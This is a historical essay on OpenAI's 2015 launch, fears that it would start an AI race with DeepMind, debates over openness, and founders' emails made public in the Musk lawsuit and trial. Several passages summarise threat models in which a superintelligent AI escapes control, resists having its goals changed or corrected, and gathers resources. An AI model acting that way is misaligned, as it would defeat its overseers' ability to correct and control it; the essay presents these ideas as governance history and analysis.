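# OpenAI's 2015 founding, fears of an AI race, and the growth of AI governance research

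## The AI-risk field before OpenAI, and what OpenAI announced

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders promised to share its work with the world. The news alarmed some people who had been warning that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Google's well-funded DeepMind laboratory in London was already trying to build machines that could learn almost anything, and these people feared that a second well-funded laboratory would start a race in which neither could be careful without falling behind. In the years that followed, research on such races, on how much developers should publish and on how rivals might cooperate grew into a field called AI governance, the study of the norms, policies and institutions that could steer the development and use of advanced AI. It is hard to tell whether the launch caused that growth, because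 the worry about races, and some of the money to study it, came first.

### The people who worried about AI

By 2014, a small community of researchers, writers and funders treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins had founded its oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, originally to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that giving such a system human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem.

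The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, came to AI more slowly. Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that AI was one danger among several there until Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009 and its AI chapter grew too large. The chapter became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. FHI shared an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis spoke. He was from the newly founded DeepMind, a laboratory that would later worry the AI-risk community.

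Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, finished a review of it in July 2015, five months before OpenAI was founded. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) credited Bostrom with demolishing the view that the risks of AI could wait, but found the closing chapters on society "fairly abstract". Bostrom had shown that cooperation between AI projects mattered a great deal, but had said little about how to get companies in a competitive market to cooperate.

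The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the youngest of these bodies, dates its founding to May 2014, with a launch event at MIT (*Our history*). The following January it gathered about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics in Puerto Rico. Nearly all of them signed an open letter calling for research to make AI safer and more beneficial, and at the end of the meeting Musk announced a $10 million gift for research grants. FLI's review of the year reported nearly 300 applications and 37 winning teams, which were to share $7 million (Conn, 2015). Most of Musk's money was for technical work. The rest would fund AI research in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015). Brundage put the share going to a centre under Bostrom at $1.5 million.

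DeepMind was building the kind of technology these institutes worried about. The company, run by Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, worked on general-purpose learning algorithms rather than programs for a single job. That ambition pointed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all human intellectual tasks. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* gave the price as $400 million; other reports went as high as $650 million. Facebook had reportedly negotiated to buy it too, so large firms were already bidding against one another for AI talent almost two years before OpenAI existed.

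### Control, takeoff and races

The case against a second competitor in AI starts from the control problem, which is how to design an AI system that does what its designers intend. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. He added that a wide range of goals would give a machine reasons to protect itself, gather resources and resist having its goals changed. Brundage's review includes an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips, following the instruction literally but not as intended.

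The time people would have to notice such a mistake depends on the speed of what Bostrom called the takeoff. A hard takeoff is a very fast jump from modest to superhuman AI. *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The system may eventually do most of the improving itself. Effort then rises with intelligence, and if the difficulty stays constant, growth becomes exponential.

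Brundage collected several doubts about this, though neither the doubters nor Bostrom could settle the question. The economist Robin Hanson thought that intelligence was a name for many separate skills, with no single place to improve them all, and that one project was therefore unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist whom OpenAI would list as an adviser in December, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI progress.

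When several teams are close to building a powerful system, and the first to finish will take most of the benefit, a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping some safety work, which takes time. The others know this and skip some too, so all of them end up less careful than they would like. Bostrom called this a race dynamic, and in his sketch a team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for its precautions. *Superintelligence 28* (March 2015), the notes for one session of an online reading group on his book, corrects this sketch. If precautions were purely a penalty, nobody would take any, with or without a race. Teams take them because the winner of a careless race suffers the disaster along with everyone else. Skipping precautions therefore raises a team's chance of winning but lowers the value of the prize, a trade-off that FHI researchers had modeled mathematically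 in 2013.

The fear of a race depends heavily on the other two ideas. If takeoff is slow, a developer that comes second by a few months loses little, and if control is easy, there is not much safety work to skip. In a comment for the same reading-group session, Brundage raised a different objection to the model. He argued that customers might reward safe products, and that AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful at all, in which case a firm trying to win would spend more on safety. He thought the model was mainly useful for prompting better ones.

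### The launch of December 2015

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, were its co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning scientist, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Seven more engineers and scientists completed the founding team. In the announcement, which did not mention Google or DeepMind, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money for shareholders. The founders thought AI might in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual task, and by then they wanted there to be a leading institution that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

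Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel and three organisations had committed a total of $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The figure was partly for show. During a lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million and that Musk had urged them to announce a billion. By OpenAI's count, the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Observers in 2015 could not know this, so anyone who feared a race was reacting to what seemed to be a billion-dollar rival.

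OpenAI's written promise on openness was moderate. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents. At least one version of the announcement also put a condition on the aim of spreading AI widely. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy that Conn (2015) posted for FLI the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. OpenAI's website now has the sentence without "safely", and Slate Star Codex quoted it that way soon after the launch, so the unconditional wording was circulating almost from the start.

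Musk and Altman went further in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex reproduced in part. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, instead of there being a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's systems might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected them to, but that they would be open source and usable by everyone instead of "just Google". Everything OpenAI made would be public, though people who adapted its work could keep their changes private.

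Levy then asked what would happen if he were Dr. Evil and used the technology. Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and he expected that, in the same way, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought the really bad position was a world with one overwhelmingly powerful AI and nothing to counteract it when it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. His argument assumes that takeoff is fairly slow, so that no AI gets far ahead of the others, and that owners can control their AIs, but readers of *Superintelligence* had learned to doubt both assumptions.

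### What could have caused the research

One can argue that the launch prompted the research that came after it. Bostrom had written about a race between imaginary projects, and Brundage's complaint about abstraction was fair. In December 2015 scholars gained a real laboratory to study, with named founders, a published budget and a policy on openness that they could judge right or wrong. The following year Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, cited recent interest in the topic and knew of no academic work that addressed it directly. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, looked back on a year of argument about openness and listed the OpenAI announcement first among the things discussed. In 2017 FHI opened a programme on AI governance. Defenders of this account can accept that the idea of a race was not new. They can say that it had been in print for some time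 without producing a field, and that a field appeared once there was a real case to study.

Yet much was already under way. On the day of the launch, MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) also reported that Cambridge and three partner universities had opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence eight days earlier, with $15 million to spend over ten years, and that a new research centre on AI strategy was hiring its first fellows, including policy analysts. In March 2015, the reading group had listed questions that resemble a governance research agenda: what produces arms races, which policies promote collaboration, and how likely governments are to nationalise a serious AGI project. Brundage wrote there that AI was already in an arms race and asked for research on its links with national security and global markets. If this account is right, OpenAI gave researchers an example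 and a reason to hurry, but had little influence on their choice of subject. Bostrom's introduction fits this account, since it gives OpenAI one sentence, after Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu.

A sceptic can go further and treat the launch as a minor event among larger ones. *Superintelligence* had made AI risk respectable and had brought in donors. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, was producing results that surprised even specialists. Bostrom (2017) began his slides for *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* with DeepMind's victory at the board game Go, tracing how the human champion went from expecting to win by a near landslide to shock. Sandberg linked the growing urgency of governance to the deep learning revolution. Rivalry between states was another influence. By 2018 FHI was publishing on China's AI capabilities,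 which would have been of interest without OpenAI. FLI's review of 2015, dated 31 December, omits OpenAI's launch, although the institute had posted the announcement three weeks before. The omission is weak evidence, since the review is mostly a list of the institute's own activities.

These accounts are hard to separate because OpenAI came partly out of the same circle. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book and paid for FLI's grants before he became OpenAI's co-chair. Sutskever spoke at an FLI dinner for journalists in June 2015. If the same worries and donors produced both OpenAI and the research, the research could have followed the launch closely without being caused by it.

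Dates are the simplest evidence of the launch's influence. A paper, job or grant from before 11 December 2015 cannot be a result of the launch, but later work is compatible with every account. Academic publishing is also slow. Brundage's four-page review took more than ten months from submission to acceptance, so an article published in late 2016 may have been started before OpenAI launched.

The reasons authors give in their papers are more direct evidence of what prompted the research. If an author writes that OpenAI's policy made the question urgent, that is evidence that the launch prompted the work, whereas an introduction that starts with Go or China suggests another cause. But authors also cite whatever is in the news to make an introduction topical, so a newsworthy example may not have been a motive. Participants' memories might help distinguish the two, but memory is unreliable here.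 Sandberg warned that his own history would be neither unbiased nor complete, and anyone looking back after ChatGPT knows how important OpenAI became, which nobody knew in 2015.

No document shows what would have happened without OpenAI, which is the most important question here. DeepMind would very likely still have won at Go in March 2016, and the Leverhulme money and Bostrom's readers would still have been there. But there would have been no laboratory that made openness part of its name. If OpenAI's launch caused much of the growth in research, that growth should have been greatest on openness and on competition between laboratories, where OpenAI changed the situation, and smallest on rivalry between states, where at first it changed almost nothing. Growth at about the same pace on all these subjects would suggest that the causes were Bostrom's book, the Leverhulme money and the progress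 of the technology.

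## Published reactions to the launch, 2015 to 2017

On the day OpenAI launched, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote in a MIRI post that he was excited to see it join the field. He was optimistic that it would produce research on alignment, another name for work on the control problem. He had been talking with Altman and Brockman as they built their team, and he looked forward to working with them. In November 2021 he struck out the sentence about his optimism and added a correction. He recalled feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and writing only from the optimism. He was recalling his mood from six years earlier, so the correction is not firm evidence either. But people who hoped to influence OpenAI had a reason to be polite, and the friendly statements of December 2015 probably understate how worried some of them were.

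### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was less diplomatic in "Should AI Be Open?", an essay he published on 17 December and FLI reposted. It opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which people who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts, and send the instructions to every household. A bomb with a small mistake in it blows up half the planet, and the other half is gone within a week.

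Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil was the wrong one, because perhaps nobody would be able to "use" a superintelligence at all. He would have counted it as a victory if even Dr. Evil could. He pictured AI development as a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about that and wants to finish first. Because testing takes years, Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. Alexander had hoped the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair in his favor.

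Publishing AI research takes away a careful team's advantage of being able to finish its safety work before anyone builds something dangerous. If Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and posts them online while it works on safety, Dr. Amoral could download them and build the AI right away. The least careful developer sets the pace, and publishing the methods expands the pool of developers from a few secretive teams to anyone with a big enough computer, which can only make its least careful member more careless.

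This conclusion depends on a hard takeoff. If AI improves slowly, there will probably be many AIs of about the same ability and time to adjust them, and Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. He gave several reasons to expect a sudden jump. It took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On a scale of the evolutionary work behind each brain, he put nematodes at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and modern humans at 100, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall within the last point. He also thought that physical trade-offs, such as the size of head that fits through a birth canal, mainly limited human intelligence. Computers do not have these limits, so after the cow stage, progress might mostly mean simulating more neurons. The scale is invented and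 evolution is a loose guide to engineering, but the argument gives a reason why early systems might give little warning of later ones.

The conclusion also depends on AI being difficult to control. After years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still sometimes directs drivers off a cliff, and Google then fixes the error. An AI more powerful than its makers might resist such a fix. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow would not establish how a superhuman one would behave, because a superhuman AI has many more ways to cause trouble. If takeoff is fast but control is easy, Dr. Evil becomes a real danger again, which Alexander took as a further reason not to give him the research. He said little about a slow takeoff with difficult control. In that case, people would see early failures and could try to correct them, so the case for secrecy is much weaker.

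Alexander later softened this part of his Slate Star Codex essay. In the version that FLI reposted, he wrote that he thought AI would go from below human level to far above it very quickly, and in a way that is very hard to control without preparation. He has since replaced this prediction with a question about what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy. The current blog version therefore makes a conditional argument, which is easier to defend.

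### Monopoly, and a competition already under way

OpenAI's founders worried about monopoly, and Alexander considered the harms one might cause. People had once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to control computing, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Copying software costs almost nothing, so he doubted that AI would do much to widen the gap between rich and poor. Governments break up or regulate companies that become too powerful. A company could overpower the government only if its AI advanced too quickly for anyone to respond, and in that case giving away research would be most dangerous. He admitted that a company might still take over in secret, but he thought that even rule by Google's Larry Page would be far better than extinction.

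In this comparison, Alexander weighed how bad the outcomes are but paid much less attention to how much openness changes the chance of each. Even if extinction were a hundred times worse than a permanent corporate dictatorship, openness would be worth the risk if it lowered the chance of dictatorship by more than a hundred times as much as it raised the chance of extinction. Alexander did not estimate either chance, and a reader could accept his ranking of the outcomes but disagree with him about those chances.

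Near the end of the essay, Alexander wrote that conversations with people in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, with several teams led by Dr. Amorals moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI seemed to him more like an act of desperation, a gamble by a Dr. Good who could not otherwise keep up. On this account, the launch was a result of a race and might also speed it up. If so, someone who began studying AI races in 2016 could have been responding to a competition that OpenAI had joined but not started. Alexander's evidence was thin. He did not name his sources or the teams, and he gave no measure of how fast anyone was moving.

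### Defenders of openness

Andrej Karpathy, a founding scientist at OpenAI, was more guarded about openness than Musk and Altman had been with Levy. In *Inside OpenAI*, an interview by Fan (2015), he said that OpenAI would share its work by default but was not obliged to share everything, so its name was in that sense a misnomer. His main concern was monopoly, and he found even a 1% chance of a groundbreaking advance scary if a few for-profit companies would own the result. He also shared some of Alexander's reasoning about takeoff. He found chimpanzee-level AI as frightening as human-level AI because evolution had gone from one level of intelligence to the other so quickly. However, it reassured him that progress in AI research had been fast but incremental. He added that OpenAI was not yet actively working on safety.

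Brockman and Sutskever made similar points when the team answered questions on Reddit, in a session that Futurism excerpted. Brockman said that benefiting humanity was the one fixed goal and everything else was a tactic. He said OpenAI would choose safety if it conflicted irreconcilably with openness. Sutskever said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI would be very careful about how it distributed a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious. He also accepted that the control problem would matter at some point, and gave the example of a robot whose goals are stored in a large neural network, which would make those goals hard to predict.

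Alexander had hoped that OpenAI would have some way of deciding what to hold back, so these answers addressed part of his objection. But a laboratory that plans to stop publishing when it sees danger has to see the danger in time. If the principles behind a cow-level AI are enough to start a hard takeoff, the most important papers may look harmless when published. The objection also reached people at the laboratories. Hassabis used Alexander's essay in private emails, and Willison (2024) later quoted a passage where Sutskever accepted that open-sourcing everything would be dangerous if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI.

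Some AI researchers thought OpenAI did not go far enough. Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues launched a petition for transparent AI. It described projects such as OpenAI as excellent steps but complained that closed development had far more money, computers and people. Like Alexander, they feared a race, but they favored the opposite policy. They thought a group that believed it was behind might endanger the public to catch up, and that transparency would let the public find out and stop it.

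Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions could afford, and to be using it fairly efficiently already, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. An AI would also need knowledge, which it could gain only as fast as it could interact with the world. Hibbard doubted that a programmer could simply add neurons. Mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of about ten thousand, but their network diameter, a measure of how many links separate one neuron from another, stays at roughly 2.6 because each neuron in a larger brain has more connections. The need for these extra connections may make large artificial brains difficult to scale up.

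If human-level AI needs that much computing, projects are hard to hide, and Hibbard expected governments to find and stop secret ones once public opinion was overwhelmingly against them. His argument relies heavily on governments acting in time. He also asked how anyone knows that Alexander's hero, Dr. Good, is good, which is harder to dismiss. Alexander had defined Dr. Good as careful, but outsiders cannot check how careful a secretive laboratory is. Hibbard also thought Alexander was too confident in regulation, since companies might capture the regulators of something as complicated as AI.

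Hibbard's defence of openness does not fit well with Altman's, which relied on there being many AIs. Hibbard predicted a few large ones, because the first successful systems would earn money that paid for more intelligence, which would earn more money. He wanted transparency so that the public could watch the owners of those systems. If he was right about computing costs, publishing the code would not give most people an AI of their own, and it would do less to help a Dr. Amoral working alone.

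Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source project OpenCog, favored open development in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. He conceded that any particular AGI might be safer with a small, well-chosen group. But he objected that Alexander's side treated the system as given, when the choice between open and closed development would affect what people built. He thought a diverse open community would produce a more robust and beneficial system, as programmers had done with the Linux operating system. He accepted that openness would make it easier for a malicious group to get hold of an AGI, but thought secrecy would make accidents more likely, both among well-meaning developers and among those with narrow commercial or military aims. He also thought a closed military project could start an arms race. Goertzel said he had no decisive argument and only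 strongly suspected that his central claim about robustness was true.

He did recognize that much of the dispute depends on how AGI will be built. If a small, simple design will give whoever knows it a dramatic lead, there is a reasonable case for keeping it secret, provided one trusts the people who hold it. If AGI is more likely to come from combining many components over years of work, outsiders have more to contribute, and the secret will probably leak as employees change jobs. Alexander's cow-level AI that needs only more neurons is close to the first scenario. In 2016 neither side had much evidence about which scenario was right.

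### Safety researchers divided

By August 2016 the safety community itself was divided over openness. Krakovna reported that many people feared one company or organisation would build AGI and choose its values, while many others feared what people might do with published AGI code. She thought both extremes were bad and suggested deciding separately how open to be about different kinds of information. Following Bostrom's paper on openness, she distinguished technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She thought openness about strategy was probably good, but that openness about technology might make a race worse in the long run.

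She thought papers and data were less dangerous to release than code, because researchers often find it hard to reproduce a neural network from a written description. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe. A developer might instead publish the objective function, which defines the program's goal, and withhold the code that pursues it. The public could then check whose values the system served without being able to run it. This compromise protects against amateurs better than against the well-staffed laboratories that matter in a race, because those laboratories can often rebuild a method from a paper.

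In *Artificial intelligence*, a profile for the Financial Times, Thornhill (2016) reported that Bostrom thought the latest AI research might be too open, but saw OpenAI's non-profit status and its aim of benefiting everyone as its main strength. Bostrom still worried that less scrupulous researchers might ignore safety in a rush to be first. He also mentioned dangers that do not require superintelligence. He said that nobody he knew wanted to open-source the software for lethal autonomous weapons, and that published surveillance tools could help a dictator prevent an uprising. Such objections to openness apply even if takeoff is slow and control is easy, so Hibbard's doubts about takeoff do not rebut them.

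### "OpenAI makes humanity less safe"

The most direct attack on OpenAI as a competitor was *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI-risk community wrote. It argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down and check its work near a dangerous threshold, but now had a credible rival in OpenAI. Each team would trust itself more than the other, so if one seemed to be hurrying, the other might release a system it believed was probably safe, in order to prevent something worse. Two well-meaning teams could therefore end up in a race. The essay also argued that OpenAI's publications would help further competitors, who might care less about safety.

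The author thought it more likely that neither laboratory was doing work relevant to superintelligence, in which case the harm was distraction. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had just made its largest grant ever to OpenAI, in return for a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The grant was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined, and Karnofsky would also spend time on OpenAI. The author had asked many people in the AI-risk community about OpenAI and found nobody who would say, as their own opinion, that its original plan was a good idea. This is one person's account of private conversations. It is surprising given Krakovna's report that many people feared a monopoly, though people can fear a monopoly and still think OpenAI was a poor answer to it.

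Readers who disagreed questioned whether DeepMind's lead had been safe. One argued that the greater danger was a monopoly, with Google using its head start to dominate everyone else, and that OpenAI made this less likely. The essay's argument depends on a leading company using its lead to be careful, which no one could test in 2017. Another reader thought openness might calm a race. He said that if he suspected a rival of a secret breakthrough, he would start his own secret project or try to sabotage theirs, but that there is little point in sabotaging public results. Someone replied that this was reasonable as a general argument, but that the reverse seemed to have happened with OpenAI. Someone else warned that giving a technology away makes it the minimum that every competitor must have.

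Other readers thought the author was worried about the wrong race. One wrote that secret projects funded by the American and Chinese governments were more dangerous, and that closing OpenAI or merging it with DeepMind would not stop them. The best reply was that having fewer plausible competitors makes it easier to negotiate a settlement or maintain a cautious standoff. A reader who had worked on machine learning at a start-up said that current systems still struggled with fairly simple language tasks, and that researchers would probably be more careful when AGI was closer. On that view, OpenAI's early publications mattered less than the habits it encouraged, and one commenter expected its effect on research culture to be a fairly large benefit.

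The author and Alexander also disagreed about when the race began. The author thought OpenAI's arrival turned a comfortable lead into a contest. Alexander had heard that a contest was already under way in December 2015, and Facebook's reported bid for DeepMind fits his account better. OpenAI could still have made the competition worse, but the claim that it ended a period of calm needs evidence about DeepMind's behaviour, which the essay doesn't provide.

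### What the critics wanted done

Most of the critics wanted less publication or more safety research. Alexander thought AI should probably be no more open-source than nuclear weapons, and hoped OpenAI would not neglect safety. The 2017 essay called for money and attention to go to alignment work, some of which Soares had hoped OpenAI would do. Goertzel and Hibbard asked for more openness. A single laboratory or donor could do any of these things alone, without finding out how rivals come to trust one another.

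Alexander came close to that subject. He blamed the danger on a failure to cooperate and feared that "cooperation problems are too hard for us", but he did not suggest that anyone study them. The petition expressed the hope that public pressure would lead to treaties on military AI, like those on biological and chemical weapons. Krakovna was more specific, asking the leading AI companies to agree on guidelines for what to share. She recognised that nobody could easily check whether a company was keeping to them, but she did not explore this problem in her article, though it is one of the main difficulties in any agreement between competitors.

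In January 2017 Bostrom presented slides that came closer to a plan for coordination. He recommended openness for the time being, while preparing for a different arrangement later. Trusted leading groups would coordinate their research or ideally pool it, develop the ability to keep science and algorithms private until it was safe to share them, and credibly commit to sharing the benefits and influence. Each step raises a research question, such as who counts as trusted or what would make the commitment credible.

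Readers left 798 comments on Alexander's post, so the launch clearly got people arguing about races and openness. The comments don't show that this alarm led to the growth of AI governance research, and none of the authors in this section reported changing jobs, applying for a grant or starting a study because of OpenAI. Bostrom's slides carry the name of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which was already hiring when OpenAI launched.

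## Private emails among the founders and their rivals

The LessWrong readers who argued in 2017 about whether OpenAI had started a race could not see its founders' emails. Many of them are public now because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of breaking a commitment to remain a non-profit. OpenAI published some emails that March in its defence. More came out through the lawsuit in November, when The Decoder (2024) reported on them, and in December OpenAI (2024) released another set in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, puts these releases in date order. The trial in spring 2026 added more, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits one by one.

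The emails leave little doubt that OpenAI's founders thought they were competing with DeepMind for researchers, results and money. They contain much less about rivals cutting safety work to finish first, which Bostrom's race dynamic also requires.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Two hours later Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quoted Altman's message from the lawsuit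 release.

A competitor in a race reasons this way, because if others will build the technology anyway, staying out achieves nothing and the only open question is who builds it first. But Altman described a front-runner with no close challenger, and he proposed to become the challenger. That supports the 2017 essay's claim that OpenAI turned a lead into a contest. Other emails fit Alexander's view that a contest already existed. Musk had pressed for the billion-dollar figure because a much smaller one would sound hopeless compared with what Google or Facebook were spending, so he saw at least two rivals.

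The founders also planned limits on openness before they launched. In a June 2015 email that later became a trial exhibit, Altman proposed that safety should be a "first-class requirement" and that the founders should keep discussing which work to open-source. Musk agreed to everything in it. In October, according to The Verge, Altman described a planned safety board as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In a 20 November email, which OpenAI has published in full, he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. When he and Musk talked to Levy three weeks later, Altman said everything would be public, which went well beyond what he had been proposing in private.

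DeepMind even influenced the search for a name. Musk's first idea was "Freemind", which he liked because it suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Brockman was less combative and hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely and got people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company.

On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind had been cornering people at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI acted on the rumour. Brockman wrote in February that the day after the launch, OpenAI had given each member of the founding team an extra $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.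 Competing for staff is a form of rivalry, but it does not necessarily make either side less careful.

### Hassabis, Sutskever and the essay

On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk about the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been praising open-source AI. He wrote that he presumed Musk realised openness would not solve the safety problem, and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?", published sixteen days earlier, for some of the more obvious arguments, said there were other considerations too, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

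Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff. He argued that if one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make things easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the short and possibly the medium term, though, he was sure that sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." The whole exchange took an hour, after adjusting for the different time zones in the surviving copies.

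Sutskever had understood Alexander's argument and accepted it under the same two conditions. He did not suggest how OpenAI would recognise that it was getting close, which was also the weak point in its public answers. The exchange shows that an argument on a psychiatrist's blog could reach the people running both laboratories in a little over two weeks. It is not good evidence that the essay changed OpenAI's policy, since Altman had been proposing controls on release for months.

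The founders made little secret of their plan to become less open. Sutskever and Brockman said similar things on Reddit, and in March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. The remark about recruitment is more revealing, because it shows that openness was partly a way of competing with DeepMind. OpenAI could not match the largest salaries, but it could offer scientists the freedom to publish, which they value. Critics who treated openness purely as a theory of safety, whether they liked the theory or not, missed this reason for it.

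In a March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted Musk's one-word reply, "Yup", as proof that he had understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. The body of the post cut off the quotation from Sutskever just before the part about recruitment, where he favored sharing everything for now. OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Musk about the email in cross-examination at the trial, according to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. Musk had sent his reply five minutes after Sutskever's email, in response to a paragraph containing several claims. The reply is reasonable evidence that Musk did not object to OpenAI becoming less open, but it does little to show that he had thought about when or how far.

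The 2024 releases hid the name of the person who had sent Musk the essay. Exhibit 516 at the trial named Hassabis, and in August Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduced the thread with his name on it. The sender's identity matters because a well-informed stranger would have had little to gain by warning Musk about openness, whereas the head of DeepMind was writing to a competitor whose openness helped it hire. But DeepMind could also use whatever OpenAI published. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run an obstacle course, and had acknowledged it in its papers. Hassabis therefore had commercial reasons both to discourage OpenAI's openness and to welcome it, and he may simply have meant what he wrote.

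Hassabis's message also invited a discussion of safety between the rivals. The founders discussed the message among themselves, and the exhibit contains no reply to him.

### "Whipped by Deepmind"

Musk's emails became more anxious during 2016. On 19 February he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He thought it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and wanted OpenAI to have a strong sense of urgency and a significant result within six to nine months. Sutskever replied more calmly that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that a field-altering result would take longer. Both messages are on OpenAI's own page.

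Two days later Brockman asked how far to go in matching other companies' pay. Musk told him to go higher, because without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wrote this a few weeks before DeepMind's program beat the human champion at Go, so the match may well have deepened his alarm but cannot have caused it.

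These emails are about who would win the AI race. In models of such races, a team's enmity is how bad it thinks a rival's success would be, and Musk's was evidently high. According to an unsigned AI Directory summary of trial coverage, Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" and once asked at a dinner whether Hassabis was evil. None of this is evidence of what Hassabis intended, but what matters in a race is what each side believes about the other. Musk, one of OpenAI's two co-chairs, believed that the leading laboratory was close to success and unfit to have it.

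In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would argue publicly that closed-source AI was wrong. He planned to reassure them, writing that OpenAI had no objection to proprietary work and might earn revenue itself one day.

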